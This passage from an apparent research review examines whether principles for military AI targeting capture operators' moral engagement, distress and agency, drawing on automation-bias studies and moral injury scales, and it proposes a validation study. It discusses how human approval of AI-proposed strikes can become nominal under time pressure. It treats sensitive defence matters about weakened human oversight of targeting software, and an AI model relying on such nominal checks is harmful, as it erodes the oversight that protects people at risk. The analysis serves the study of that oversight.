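The British principle comes closest to covering the operator's moral state. It applies to the ministry's own personnel as well as to civilians and targets, and it mentions wellbeing. *Dependable AI in Defence*, a 2024 policy, sets out how the ministry's teams should apply the principles. An assessor could use the principle to ask whether a targeting screen leaves analysts ashamed or numb. But the principle doesn't mention shame or numbness and gives no method for detecting them, so another assessor could look only at eye strain and shift length. The Political Declaration is more specific about automation bias,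 but it treats training as the remedy and has no provision for states to measure whether the training works.

The UN talks are further from covering the operator's moral state. In November 2026, countries agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons but left its legal status open, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", and the United States and Russia opposed binding rules, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS. The conference president said the work would clarify which weapons international humanitarian law allows states to prohibit and which they can only regulate. The Red Cross wants a ban on unpredictable weapons and on those that directly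 target people. These proposals could spare some operators from supervision tasks that are impossible to perform, but only as a side effect of restricting the weapon.

### Better software, less checking

The White House memorandum defines reliability as "the ability of a system to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". A laboratory can test this property of the system without an operator present. The definition does not cover whether an operator would notice a failure, and improving the system can make operators less likely to notice one.

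In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, non-pilots watched for failures in an automated engine monitor while also doing a tracking task and managing fuel. They caught only about a third of the failures when the automation's failure rate stayed constant, compared with about four-fifths when it varied. When monitoring was their only job, they caught nearly all of them. Constant low reliability had much the same effect as constant high reliability, although the experiment is sometimes taken to show that people stop checking highly reliable machines. Steady performance and competing tasks seem to have caused the complacency, and operators of a mature targeting system in a busy headquarters would face both.

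A 2007 experiment by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman is closer to military work. Eighteen people did a simulated targeting task with software that either organised the information or recommended a decision. At the higher of two levels of system reliability, wrong output reduced accuracy more when the software recommended a decision than when it organised information. One explanation is that people who receive organised information still have to make a choice, and may notice that something doesn't fit. The researchers advised designers to let users inspect the raw data if perfect recommendations can't be guaranteed.

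Reduced checking does not always lead to more mistakes. If the software makes N recommendations, a share q of them are wrong, and the analyst catches a share v of the wrong ones, the number of errors that get through is

E = Nq(1 − v)

With invented numbers for 1,000 recommendations:

| Software | Wrong recommendations | Share the analyst catches | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 100 | 80% | 20 |
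| Better version | 30 | 20% | 24 |
| Much better version | 10 | 20% | 8 |

The better version makes fewer than a third as many errors as the old one, but more errors reach the target because the analyst has relaxed. The much better version is safest overall, even though the analyst checks no more than before. A commander could reasonably prefer it, but could not reasonably claim that the analyst's approval still provides much human judgment. A test that counted only the software's errors would miss the increase in errors reaching the target with the better version. Counting only final errors would not reveal the analyst's inattention when using the much better version.

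The words "under given conditions" also matter, because a system that works in one setting can fail in another. Devitt describes an AI model that learned to predict serious COVID-19 from scans of patients, some standing and some lying down. The sickest patients were more likely to be lying down, so the model learned to use their position. Such a model could do well in tests on similar scans and fail in a clinic where everybody lies down. Similarly, targeting software might learn that fighters in one city drive a certain kind of truck, and then fail in a farming district where everyone drives one. Its users would still trust it when they reached that district, because it had worked for months in the city.

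### What explanations change

Transparency is supposed to help people notice such failures. It might also remind them of what is at stake, depending on what the software explains. Suppose a program flags a man in an apartment. It could show the analyst why it chose him, such as that his phone often travels with a known commander's phone, or it could show that approving a strike would probably also kill the family downstairs.

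Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, compared these kinds of explanation in a firefighting simulation. They recruited 72 people through their university and personal contacts, most of them aged 25 to 34. Each participant supervised two software agents, one at a time, as they searched a burning building. The agent estimated each decision's moral sensitivity on a scale from zero to six and handed the decision to the participant if the estimate was above a threshold. The threshold was 3.5 for one agent and 5.0 for the other, which therefore kept more decisions. Participants could take a decision back from the agent or return one to it.

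The estimates came from a survey in which 54 people rated situations described by features that expert firefighters had chosen. For the decision whether to send a firefighter in to rescue a critically injured victim, the formula was

M = 6.47 − 0.050R − 1.91T − 0.48D

where R is the number of minutes before the building might collapse, T is 1 if the temperature is below the safety threshold and 0 if it is above, and D is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire and 0 if not. With 40 minutes left, a high temperature and a distant victim, M is 4.47. The less autonomous agent would ask the participant to decide, and the more autonomous one would decide alone. With 25 minutes left, M is 5.22 and both would ask.

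Everyone saw the options and the estimated sensitivity. One group saw nothing more, a second also saw how much each feature had contributed to the estimate, and a third also saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option. The third group overrode the agents' allocations more often and made more decisions themselves. With the more autonomous agent, the difference grew once the sensitivity passed about 4.1. Showing how much each feature contributed, which resembles what engineers often mean by an explanation, had no reliable effect.

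However, the effect on behaviour was small. The association between explanation and behaviour, measured by Cramér's V, was 0.086 on a scale from 0 to 1. The published statistics imply that this calculation treated about 1,900 decisions, or 26 per participant, as independent, so a few people who took back nearly everything could have strongly influenced the result. A separate analysis that allowed for repeated measurements of the same people also found an effect, so the result is probably not just an artefact of treating the decisions as independent.

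Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people take on greater moral responsibility when agents explain consequences. Their evidence supports this in the sense that people took over more decisions, but it doesn't show that they felt more responsible. In interviews with 22 participants, five of those who saw consequences gave human control and responsibility as a reason for taking decisions back, as did four of those who saw contributing features. Someone may also take a decision back because they expect to decide better than the agent.

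The study did ask about responsibility, but only as one part of a combined score for meaningful human control, which explanations did not significantly change. The score combined five measures, each converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

- how much control people felt they had
- how much they knew about the situation
- how well they understood the agent
- how appropriately they intervened
- how morally responsible they held themselves and the agent

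The overall score was the lowest of the five measures. A participant whose lowest measure was 0.5, for understanding the agent, would score 0.5 overall even if an explanation raised their responsibility measure from 0.7 to 1. Using the lowest measure makes sense if control is only as strong as its weakest part. But responsibility was the lowest in only about 12% of cases, so a change in it could easily leave the overall score the same. The responsibility measure also averaged ratings for the participant and the agent, so it would not isolate how responsible participants felt. It therefore remains unclear whether explaining consequences changes how responsible people feel.

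Asking operators whether a system keeps them in control is not enough, because they may not notice how many decisions it leaves to them. One agent passed about 71% of decisions to the participants and the other passed only 19%. Trust in the agents' morality and the overall control score were both higher with the less autonomous agent, but only 53% of participants noticed that it left them more decisions.

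Applying the findings to targeting raises two further problems. First, the researchers wrote the list of consequences by hand for a task they had designed, whereas targeting software would have to predict who is in a building. If it missed a family inside, its explanation of the consequences could reassure the analyst when she ought to be worried. Second, the participants could act on what they learned by taking the decision back. An analyst who sees the likely deaths but has no practical way to refuse may become more distressed without being better able to help.

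More information may also lower felt responsibility. In the Belgian radar task, cadets rated themselves less responsible when a colour scale showed them the risk to allied soldiers. The scale made the calculation easier, while Verhagen's list of consequences gave people reasons to disagree with the agent. This may explain the different results, but the studies also measured different things.

Even the wording of an explanation can matter. Lo Bue and colleagues summarise an experiment by Petersen and Almor in which describing the same kind of system as an agent ("Dr. AI advised") or as a tool ("The AI system was used to advise") changed how people assigned responsibility for harm, especially people with little experience of such systems. A new analyst might therefore respond differently to "Maven recommends" than to "your search found", even if the evidence on the screen is the same. The experiment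 concerned responsibility for harm caused by an AI, so its result may not apply to how people judge their own approvals.

### What experts mean by control

The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" doesn't define what is appropriate. This flexibility has some merit, because defending a ship from missiles and attacking an apartment block call for different kinds of control, but it also leaves testers without a definite standard to test against. Advocates of meaningful human control want a stronger standard but disagree about what it should contain.

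Van Diggelen and colleagues studied that disagreement in *Capturing the design space of meaningful human control in military systems*. They used the repertory grid, an interview method that draws out the distinctions people make without giving them a list in advance. Each expert heard descriptions of eight military systems, some realistic and some hypothetical. The interviewer then presented three at a time and asked which two were alike in terms of control and how the third differed. An expert might answer that two of the systems wait for an order and the third acts without one. Each contrast became a scale on which the expert rated all eight systems.

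The researchers added a scale from "morally permissible" to "morally wrong". Comparing it with the other scales shows which distinctions correlate with an expert's moral judgment. If an officer's ratings for "acts on its own initiative" rise with her ratings for "morally wrong", initiative probably matters to her view of acceptable control. But with only eight cases, one person's correlation must be about 0.7 to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the method is better at suggesting which distinctions might matter than at proving that they do.

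This is the study that Lo Bue and colleagues summarise. The experts agreed on the need for moral sensitivity but not on how much initiative a system may take. For example, an officer and a philosopher might both think that proposing targets in a city demands great moral sensitivity from the analyst, but disagree about whether the software should be allowed to start the process.

This agreement is useful because it makes the operator's moral perception part of meaningful control. An armed force that adopted the experts' view could not show such control just by having an approval button. But the experts rated how much moral sensitivity a job needs. They did not measure how much any operator has, or whether it lasts through a night shift. Moral sensitivity might even be most needed in the jobs where people find it hardest to sustain.

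### Present but unable to judge

A person can be formally in charge but lack the time to judge. Suppose ten analysts each need four minutes to examine a proposed target, so together they can examine 150 an hour. If new software proposes 600 an hour, they have one minute for each, but they can still satisfy a rule that a human must approve every strike. American planners expect this kind of pressure. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes an unpublished targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, which says that AI will "increase the tempo of operations". Under the doctrine, planners also anticipate moving from systems in which a human initiates an action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

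The same doctrine acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not provide them. It also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, according to Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the reporting. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may be true, but it doesn't show how many seconds the human has to decide or what happens to someone who asks for more time.

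Extra time won't help an analyst who lacks the right information. Devitt distinguishes the cognitive tasks that AI might take over in targeting. When software labels an object as a truck, the analyst may be able to check the image herself. When it combines thermal images, locations and past movements to infer who is at a meeting and why, checking the image is not enough, and she would need to know when that way of combining sources tends to fail. Devitt concludes that people who can't critically engage with the output are not sufficiently informed to be responsible for it, wherever the organisation places them in relation to "the loop".

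The analyst may also have the time and the information but not feel entitled to refuse. For example, her screen might let her approve a target with one click, while rejecting one opens a form and alerts her commander. Officially, she has the same authority to do either. But after a few uncomfortable conversations about rejected targets, she may begin to treat approval as routine and rejection as something she must justify. She may feel moral distress if she thinks the targets are wrong, or become disengaged if she gradually stops asking whether they are.

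*Crisis Governance at the Joints* argues that a principle can help produce such a screen. An organisation turns the principle into a procedure, such as a checklist or an audit trail, and then into a prompt that the operator must answer. For example, "human judgment" might become a box labelled "I have reviewed this target". Operators may then keep formal responsibility but lose "the practical conditions for meaningful interruption, dissent or alternative interpretation". The paper is a narrative review mainly about civil disaster response, and it does not establish how often military screens work this way. Researchers could test the argument by comparing rejection rates on two screens that differ only in how much work a rejection takes.

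Interviews can help to explain why an operator did not intervene. *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* recommends talking to operators after a simulation if they failed to intervene when they should have. An operator who was overwhelmed by messages needs a robot that sends fewer of them, whereas one who did not recognise a morally sensitive situation needs more training. An interviewer studying targeting should also consider that an analyst may have seen the problem in time but thought it pointless to object. More training would make this analyst more aware of a problem she already knew about and could not change.

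### A safety scorecard for targeting

The most practical existing tools come from workplace safety. Devitt proposes adapting an Australian scorecard for the health and safety risks of AI at work to identify cognitive and psychological risks that bear on an operator's moral responsibility. The original scorecard combines Australia's AI ethics principles with principles of good work design and the stages of adopting a system, from the first idea to daily use. Its developers drew up and tested their list of risks with organisations that had adopted AI, not with targeting units.

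This approach improves on general principles because it makes the employer look for hazards before anyone is hurt. If a unit proposed that analysts review strikes alone for eight hours, with no chance to learn the outcomes, an assessor could record isolation and lack of feedback as hazards. The unit could then add a second analyst before the software arrives. The assessor wouldn't need to decide whether any particular analyst was morally injured.

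For the same reason, the scorecard does not measure the operator's moral state. Two analysts who share the desk face the same hazards and so get the same scorecard, even if one is sleepless with guilt and the other is indifferent. An assessment might also improve when the organisation adds a safeguard on paper, such as a right to request a break, even if nobody feels able to use it. Researchers should therefore treat the results as predictions about risk and check them against what later happens to the operators.

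Devitt also uses the Responsible AI in Defence Toolkit, a checklist for describing a military AI system. It covers what the system does, how it interacts with its operators, where a force will use it and what controls apply. A developer's answers would help a researcher decide what to measure. But the developer could complete the section on human interaction without asking operators how responsible they felt.

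### Is AI policy the right place for this?

There is a good case for leaving the operator's moral state out of AI principles. The White House memorandum covers national security software in general, and much of it has nothing to do with killing. Moral injury also affects people who fire rifles and artillery, so a separate rule for AI could give its operators protections that other personnel lack. Armed forces already have instructors, clinicians and human factors specialists. A clinician is better placed than a weapons-approval board to deal with guilt, and an operator may speak more freely to a clinician.

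The argument depends on whether those existing systems would detect the problem. Training is the one that AI policy mentions most. The memorandum orders a curriculum so that personnel can use AI in accordance with guidance and understand its capabilities and limitations. That should help an analyst recognise when the software is likely to fail. But an analyst who has learned about automation bias may still accept the six-hundredth target of the night without checking it, and a test of her knowledge would not reveal this.

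Military health services are better prepared for harm after the event. American service members have an annual health assessment that screens for depression, post-traumatic stress and alcohol misuse, and those who deploy have additional mental health checks. An analyst who works from a base at home may never formally deploy, but she might still be identified at her annual assessment if guilt has made her depressed. An analyst who has become indifferent to the people on her screen would probably pass, because indifference at work is not an illness. Congress has ordered a study of how common moral injury is among drone crews, but this does not create a routine check for indifference.

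Human-factors testing is the most promising opportunity to measure operators' moral state, because it already has operators try new screens before a system enters service. American acquisition rules require programmes to plan for human factors, training and occupational health together. Directive 3000.09 also requires that trained operators can readily understand a weapon's interface and see the system's status. Testers can check this by asking operators to explain a display or switch off a function. They often also measure errors, speed, situation awareness and workload.

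These measures could make disengagement look like good design. In the NASA Task Load Index, a common workload questionnaire, people rate a task's mental, physical and time demands, their effort and frustration, and how well they think they performed. As with self-rated situation awareness, an analyst who accepts every recommendation without checking could score better than a careful colleague who argues with her commander, because the colleague would report a heavier workload. If the test included few wrong recommendations, the first analyst would also be faster and nearly as accurate, and the designers might choose the screen that encouraged less checking.

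So the defence of current policy is right about who should do the work but overstates what they already do. AI principles could require the people who test a targeting system to report how many planted errors operators catch, whether operators can refuse a recommendation in practice, and how responsible they feel for the result. The principles would not need to include a theory of moral injury. The memorandum could be a basis for this requirement, since it orders standard methods for testing AI and proposes a test range for national security uses. However, it does not specify that those methods must cover the operator as well as the software.

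The table sets out what the usual tests of each principle can establish, and what they leave out.

| Principle | What is tested | What is left unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| System reliability | How often the system fails under stated conditions | Whether operators still catch its errors as it improves |
| Transparency | Whether trained operators understand the display and the system's status | Whether an explanation changes their attention to people at risk, their felt responsibility or their distress |
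| Human judgment | Whether a person has the formal power to approve, reject or stop an attack | Whether that person has enough time and information, and feels able to refuse |
| Human responsibility | Whether the organisation has named someone who is answerable | Whether that person feels answerable, or feels more responsible than their actual control warrants |

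## What would it take to validate a measure for this work?

An armed force that wanted to know how responsible its operators feel, or how much distress a targeting screen causes them, would have to borrow an instrument from another field. A search on December 4, 2026 found none built for people who supervise AI-enabled weapons. It was a brief search of preprints and the open web that did not reach the medical literature, so one may exist, and armed forces may have others that they have not published. These are the nearest candidates:

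| Instrument | Tested on | Missing for supervisors of AI-enabled weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Moral disengagement propensity scale | Employees, students, Spanish adults | Items on targeting and on blaming software; a score for a single shift |
| Measure of Moral Distress for Healthcare Professionals | Hospital staff | Situations from targeting work |
| Moral Injury Events Scale | US Marines, other military groups, drone crews | A way to separate lasting harm from exposure |
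| Moral Injury Outcome Scale | Veterans and serving personnel in five countries, nurses, Canadian public safety personnel | Items on lost trust in software or in one's own judgment; a tested cutoff |
| Moral Injury and Distress Scale | Veterans, healthcare workers, first responders | Data from remote operators; separate scores for distress and injury |
| Temporal binding | Students, online volunteers, cadets, soldiers | Stable individual scores; a way to handle effects that come minutes later |
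| Ratings of felt responsibility | Cadets, some officers, online volunteers | Evidence that a rating predicts later conduct |
| Devitt's interview probes | Proposed only | Results from operators; rules for classifying answers |

The closest attempt with soldiers is about human control. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, proposed three measures. The first is how much control people feel they have. The second is "moral ability", meaning whether they had the expertise, time and situation awareness to decide well. The third is whether team members say afterwards that they found the team's decisions ethically appropriate.

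Eight soldiers tried an early scenario in virtual reality, walking on a treadmill with an unarmed robot dog after an explosion in a block of flats. Participants said that not knowing what the robot was doing out of sight weakened their experience of control. Some also wanted control without having to approve many of the robot's actions. These comments are useful to designers, but they do not validate a score. The third measure also has a weakness, since an operator who has stopped caring may find every decision appropriate.

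### The model to copy

The development of the Moral Injury Outcome Scale is a good model because Litz and colleagues published each step, including some that went badly.

| Stage | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| I. Interviews and item writing | 72 veterans and serving personnel, 76 clinicians and chaplains | About 300 statements, reduced to 34 |
| II. Factor structure | About 1,500 people in two Canadian samples and one each from the US, UK and Australia | 14 statements in two groups, shame and violated trust |
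| III. Comparison with other measures | 622 people in the US, Australia and Israel, plus 18 for a retest | Strong correlations with related problems; one failed prediction |

Before writing any items, researchers need a definition that states what the measure excludes. To keep PTSD and depression out of the scale, Litz and colleagues coded everything in the interviews and then removed the typical symptoms of both. They also removed positive outcomes. These exclusions gave the scale distinctive content, but they also partly decided what the syndrome would include before anyone completed the scale. Litz and colleagues acknowledge that an independent team might have reached different definitions.

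The general definition of moral engagement needs similar limits. A questionnaire could limit it to noticing, during the task, who could be harmed, and accepting that one is accountable for one's own part. Workload, trust in the software and guilt about past strikes would then not count as moral engagement. *Moral orienting systems* describes the history of moral injury scales as a tension between "psychometric precision" and "conceptual breadth". The narrow definition leaves out things operators care about, such as pride in having protected a patrol, but a score that included them would be hard to interpret.

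### From operators' accounts to items

In the interviews, veterans and serving personnel described the military experience that most troubled them morally and how their lives had changed. Clinicians and chaplains described what they had seen in others. The researchers sorted the effects into six areas: self-perception, moral thinking, social life, self-sabotage, moral emotions, and beliefs about meaning and purpose.

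Members of the consortium then wrote the 300 statements and kept the 49 they rated as central. Nineteen staff who were unfamiliar with the project tried to match each statement to one of the six areas, and the researchers kept the 27 statements that at least half of the sorters agreed on. Agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.45 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers then added seven statements to cover content they thought was missing, for a total of 34.

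Slightly more than half of the interviewees were clinicians or chaplains, who mostly meet people in trouble. That suits a scale of moral injury but would work badly for moral disengagement, because people rarely seek help for indifference. Researchers studying operators should therefore select analysts at random from the duty roster and ask about an ordinary decision as well as the worst one. If an analyst can barely remember approving a strike a few days earlier, that may reveal more about her engagement than a vivid account of the worst night of her career. The probes in *Bad, mad, and cooked* could serve for both kinds of decision.

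Such interviews might produce statements like these, each about the last shift:

- **Engagement:** "I thought about who else might be near the target."
- **Distress:** "I approved something that I would have checked further if I had been allowed to."
- **Agency:** "My decision affected whether the attack went ahead."

Questionnaire writers often reverse some items, so that agreement raises the score on some and lowers it on others. This helps catch people who agree with everything, but *Moral Injury and COVID‐Related Stress Among Post‐9/11 Veterans* notes that mixing positive and negative wording complicates the structure of a ten-item military scale, because answers cluster partly by wording instead of meaning.

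### What people think the question means

In a cognitive interview, people answer a draft item and explain how they understood it. For "I could have stopped the attack", one supervisor may think of his legal authority, another of the half second he had, and a third of whether his commander would have backed him. Each might agree or disagree for a different reason. Splitting the item into "I had the authority to stop the attack" and "I had enough time to stop it" would make the answers comparable.

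Litz and colleagues concede that they could have been more systematic in seeking feedback on the items. But even careful checks of wording don't guarantee that a scale will work in a new group. *Occupational Moral Injury and Professional Quality of Life*, a study of Greek nurses, describes a forward and backward translation of a moral injury scale, followed by a debriefing on its meaning. When the researchers tested the expected five-part structure, they found an error index (RMSEA) of 0.111. Litz and colleagues treat anything above 0.10 as a poor fit, but the Greek researchers considered the structure adequate because other indices were better.

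### Finding the structure, then confirming it

Factor analysis looks for groups of items whose answers rise and fall together, which may reflect one underlying state. The usual model of a person's answer to one item is

x = a + bF + e

where F is the person's level of the underlying state (the factor), b is how strongly the item reflects it, a is the answer expected when F is zero, and e is noise.

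Litz and colleagues gave the 34 statements to 533 Canadian veterans. Two methods suggested five factors, but three of these rested on only a few statements. Other methods and the researchers' theory supported two factors. The researchers then dropped 20 statements, nine of them partly to keep the number of statements in each factor about equal. For the remaining 14, the first factor accounted for 42% of the variation in answers and the second for only 6%.

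The researchers next tested the two-factor structure on people whose data they had not used to choose it, and it fitted acceptably in the American, British and second Canadian samples. This mattered because a structure chosen to suit one sample can reflect chance features of that sample. But a good fit for two factors does not prove that two scores are more useful than one, especially when the factors correlate as strongly as they did here (0.65 to 0.78).

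The scale has stayed consistent in some later groups. *Association of potential morally injurious events, moral injury and somatic symptoms* found a reliability of 0.95 among British veterans, and *Exploring the association between moral injury and posttraumatic stress symptoms* found 0.86 for shame and 0.80 for trust among Canadian public safety personnel. *Validation of the Moral Injury Outcome Scale in acute care nurses* tested it in hospitals. In *Psychometric properties of the Czech moral injury symptom scale*, Vlckova, Janouskova and Bankovska-Motlova (2025) tested a different instrument on 694 Czech healthcare providers and found a reliability of only 0.62, although they still judged it valid and reliable. A targeting unit that borrowed a scale would have to test it again.

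### Does the score hold still?

A measure of lasting harm should change little over two uneventful weeks, while a measure of engagement during a shift should change when the work changes. Researchers therefore have to decide in advance how much change is acceptable. Litz and colleagues accepted a difference of up to 14 points between total scores taken a week apart, a quarter of the 56-point scale. The observed differences mostly stayed within about 9 points, but with only 17 people, the true upper limit could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 13.

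Retesting 100 operators would narrow that range to about 3 points if their scores varied to the same degree. Researchers should choose a fortnight without a strike or a software update, and ask operators about both afterwards.

### The same score from different seats

Two groups' average scores are comparable only if the items work the same way in both groups, a property called measurement invariance. In the equation, the groups need the same factors and the same values of a and b. Otherwise, a difference in scores can come from how the job affects people's answers to the items, rather than from a difference in what the items are meant to measure.

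Suppose a user of a decision-support system and a supervisor of an autonomous weapon have the same sense of agency, F = 2, and both rate the statement "I could have prevented the attack." For both, b = 1. The user has plenty of time to reject a proposal, so a = 2 and the expected answer is a + bF = 4. The supervisor has only seconds, so a = 1 and the expected answer is 3. A researcher who compared the answers directly would wrongly conclude that the supervisor feels less agency.

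*Assessing moral injury in health care workers living in secular societies* addresses a similar problem in hospitals, where an item about being unable to provide one's usual standard of care may not suit staff who never treat patients. The study found the same factor structure in front-line and other staff, and no significant difference in the item loadings (b). This supports using the scale in both groups, but comparing their average scores would also require equal item intercepts (a).

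The Moral Injury Outcome Scale met this stricter requirement only in part. The American and British samples each differed from the Canadian one until the researchers allowed one item to vary, "I feel like I don't deserve a good life" for the Americans and "People don't deserve second chances" for the British. The abstract calls the scale invariant across countries, but "partially invariant" would be more accurate. The tests didn't include the Hebrew version, so they can't explain why Israelis scored so much lower than Americans.

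Validation should also compare groups other than nations and roles. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* warns that software trained to infer attention or stress from neurotypical operators' physiological signals may misclassify people whose signals are atypical. A physiological measure of engagement would need the same checks as a questionnaire.

### Predicting something that happens later

The main studies of the Outcome Scale all measured people only once, so they cannot show that a high score predicts later harm. The scale also has no tested cutoff. *Moral Injury Outcome Scale (MIOS) Study* (Dell, Jones and colleagues, 2022), the report on the Australian part of the project, gives a guide that labels scores of 14 to 28 as mild moral injury, 29 to 42 as moderate and 35 to 56 as severe. The last two ranges overlap, so a score of 38 is both moderate and severe. Americans who reported no morally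 injurious event scored 20.9 on average, which the guide would label mild moral injury.

*Mapping moral injury* describes a structured interview for current and former service members. The interview is meant to help clinicians understand a patient, and it gives no cutoff or severity score. To use the interview for prediction, researchers would need to turn it into ratings and show that two interviewers agree on them.

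An operator measure should also predict something that existing measures don't. Depression scores, workload and the number of strikes a person has witnessed may already predict who becomes unwell. A clinic has no reason to collect a moral distress score that doesn't improve that prediction, even if the score has a clear factor structure.

### Three scores, several methods

A single total for engagement, distress and agency would hide differences that a commander needs to see when choosing how to help operators. An operator who cares about the people on screen but has no time to check would score high on engagement, high on distress and low on agency. An indifferent colleague could score low on all three, and someone with plenty of time and a real power to refuse might be engaged, calm and in control. More time would help the rushed operator but do little for the indifferent one.

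The three scores should also come from more than one method, because answers to different questionnaires can agree for reasons unrelated to what they measure. Someone who is tired or gloomy, for example, may choose the more negative answer throughout. Every comparison measure in the third stage of the Outcome Scale's development was another questionnaire in the same online survey, which probably inflated some of the correlations. Dell and colleagues also found that total scores rose with psychopathic traits (0.34), contrary to the prediction. They suggest unconscious shame could explain this, but a simpler possibility is that callous people readily agree that others don't deserve second chances. If so, hardened operators could get scores similar to those of morally injured ones.

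Measuring behaviour alone would be no more reliable. *Bad, mad, and cooked* suggests that operators who have lost real control may overtrust the automation to relieve themselves of responsibility, or work around it to regain control. The same feeling of lost control could therefore lead one analyst to override the system very rarely and another to do so very often.

Researchers can check for these problems with a multitrait–multimethod matrix, which correlates several states measured one way with the same states measured another way. The correlations below are hypothetical and contain no measurement noise. "Extra attention to people" is measured in exercises with paired planted errors. It is the share of errors an analyst catches when a person is at risk, minus the share caught when no one is.

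| Questionnaire score | Extra attention to people | Interviewer's rating of distress | Interviewer's rating of agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Distress | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| Agency | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.5 |

The diagonal values compare two measures of the same state, so they should be the strongest. They should also exceed the correlations among the three questionnaires. Engagement and distress should correlate positively but weakly overall, because caring about a target is distressing mainly when the operator can't act on that concern. The correlation should be stronger among operators who lack the time or power to refuse.

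One result suggests that the Outcome Scale's shame and trust scores measure different things. Among Australians, the shame score correlated at 0.58 with a measure of guilt about a traumatic event, while the trust score correlated at only 0.03. Litz and colleagues also expected anger to be more strongly related to violated trust than to shame, but it was related about equally to both in all three countries.

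### How noise hides a relationship

Unreliable scores make real correlations look smaller. If two states have a true correlation of *r* and their measures have score reliabilities of *p* and *q*, the correlation that a researcher should expect to see is

r × √(pq)

Suppose the engagement questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8 and the exercise measure only 0.4, because each analyst meets few planted errors. The true correlation of 0.5 in the first cell of the matrix would then appear as

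0.5 × √(0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 0.28

Even if the two methods measured exactly the same thing, they would correlate at only 0.57, so it would be a mistake to dismiss the questionnaire because of a correlation of 0.28.

The comparison can also mislead in the other direction. If the engagement and distress questionnaires had a true correlation of 0.3 and reliabilities of 0.8 each, the observed correlation would be 0.24. If mood slightly affected answers to both questionnaires, it could raise that correlation above 0.28, and engagement would then seem more closely related to distress than to the behavioural measure of engagement.

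Noise also raises the number of people needed. For an 80% chance of detecting a correlation at the usual 5% threshold, a researcher needs about 30 people if the correlation is 0.5 and nearly 100 if it is 0.28. Running the exercise in three sessions with independent errors would raise its reliability from 0.4 to about 0.67 and the expected correlation to 0.37, and the researcher would then need fewer than 60 people.

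Researchers can instead divide the observed correlation by √(pq) to estimate the true one, but this also widens the uncertainty. With 100 people, the 95% interval around 0.28 runs from about 0.09 to 0.45. After correction it runs from 0.16 to 0.80, even if the researchers know both reliabilities exactly.

### Few operators, rare harm, new software

More than 2,100 people answered questionnaires in the second and third stages of the Outcome Scale's development, and Litz and colleagues recommend at least 200 for each confirmatory factor analysis. Recruiting participants was hard even among veterans. The Australian team hoped to interview up to 40 former service members and up to 30 clinicians and chaplains, but recruited 15 former service members and 12 clinicians and chaplains. It also excluded one group of serving personnel who had been in Afghanistan, because other research and inquiries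 were already studying them too much.

Remote crews have had less attention, since most research on moral injury has focused on personnel in the field (AFRL, 2026). Participants would be hardest to find among supervisors of autonomous weapons, who are few and may work in secret units. Decision-support systems have many more users, though many may never propose a target. Maven alone had over 20,000 users in 2025. Researchers could establish the factor structure with these users and then check whether it holds for supervisors. Litz and colleagues did something similar for their 118 Australians, using a model that tests whether group membership shifts the answers and that needs a smaller sample.

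Researchers could work around some of the limits that secrecy imposes. Respondents to the Outcome Scale can give the type of event without describing it, and about a quarter of one Australian sample chose to write nothing. A researcher with security clearance could record whether the operator had time to check and the power to stop, then release only those codes. Basic factor analysis requires only the item averages and the relationships between items, so several nations could pool these without sharing individual answers. Operators might still not trust such an arrangement enough to answer honestly.

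It is harder to validate a measure against rare harms. If 2% of operators developed a disabling moral injury each year, a study that followed 200 operators for a year would find about four cases. That is too few to test a prediction, and collecting 50 cases would take 2,500 operator-years. Researchers could study more common outcomes, such as a rise in shame or a transfer request, but a score that predicts transfer requests might not predict injury.

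The software will change while researchers validate the measure. An update that adds a civilian-risk display could alter both how operators feel and what they mean by "I checked the target". Researchers should record the version in use, keep a core set of items that apply to every version, and repeat the invariance tests after any major update. They should also keep one version unchanged for exercises, so that later groups can work through the same cases on the same screen.

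*Crisis Governance at the Joints* describes adaptive software that takes over more tasks when signals such as brain activity, heart rate or eye movements suggest that the operator is overloaded. If overloaded operators then reported little agency, the cause might be the software taking work away from them rather than the overload itself. A validation study would have to switch this feature off or vary it at random.

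### A study in exercises and afterwards

Once a draft questionnaire had passed the earlier stages, a study could test it with 150 serving operators from several countries. That leaves about 100 if a third drop out, just enough to detect a correlation of 0.28. Each operator would work at three levels of autonomy:

| Level | The software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Marks objects in the video | Chooses a target and approves the attack |
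| Middle | Proposes a target | Accepts or rejects it |
| High | Selects and attacks targets within limits | Sets the limits beforehand and can stop an attack |

The high level includes what van Diggelen and colleagues call prior control, in which people make the moral decision before the situation arises. Operators would therefore rate their responsibility separately for setting the limits and for letting an attack proceed.

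The three levels can come in six orders, and 25 operators would follow each. Faas and colleagues calculated that they needed 271 people to have a 95% chance of finding a medium-sized effect across four separate groups. Fewer are enough when each person serves as their own comparison. Seeing all three levels may affect operators' answers, as it may have on the radar grid, so the researchers should also compare answers from only the first level each operator encountered, which would give 50 people per level.

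The software would be equally accurate at every level, because otherwise operators might feel less responsible simply because they were relying on a better system. Each level would have 120 cases with 12 planted errors, six of which would endanger a person. In half the cases, the time limit would be too short for a proper check. This would create the obstacle that moral distress requires, and the researchers would control who faces it and when.

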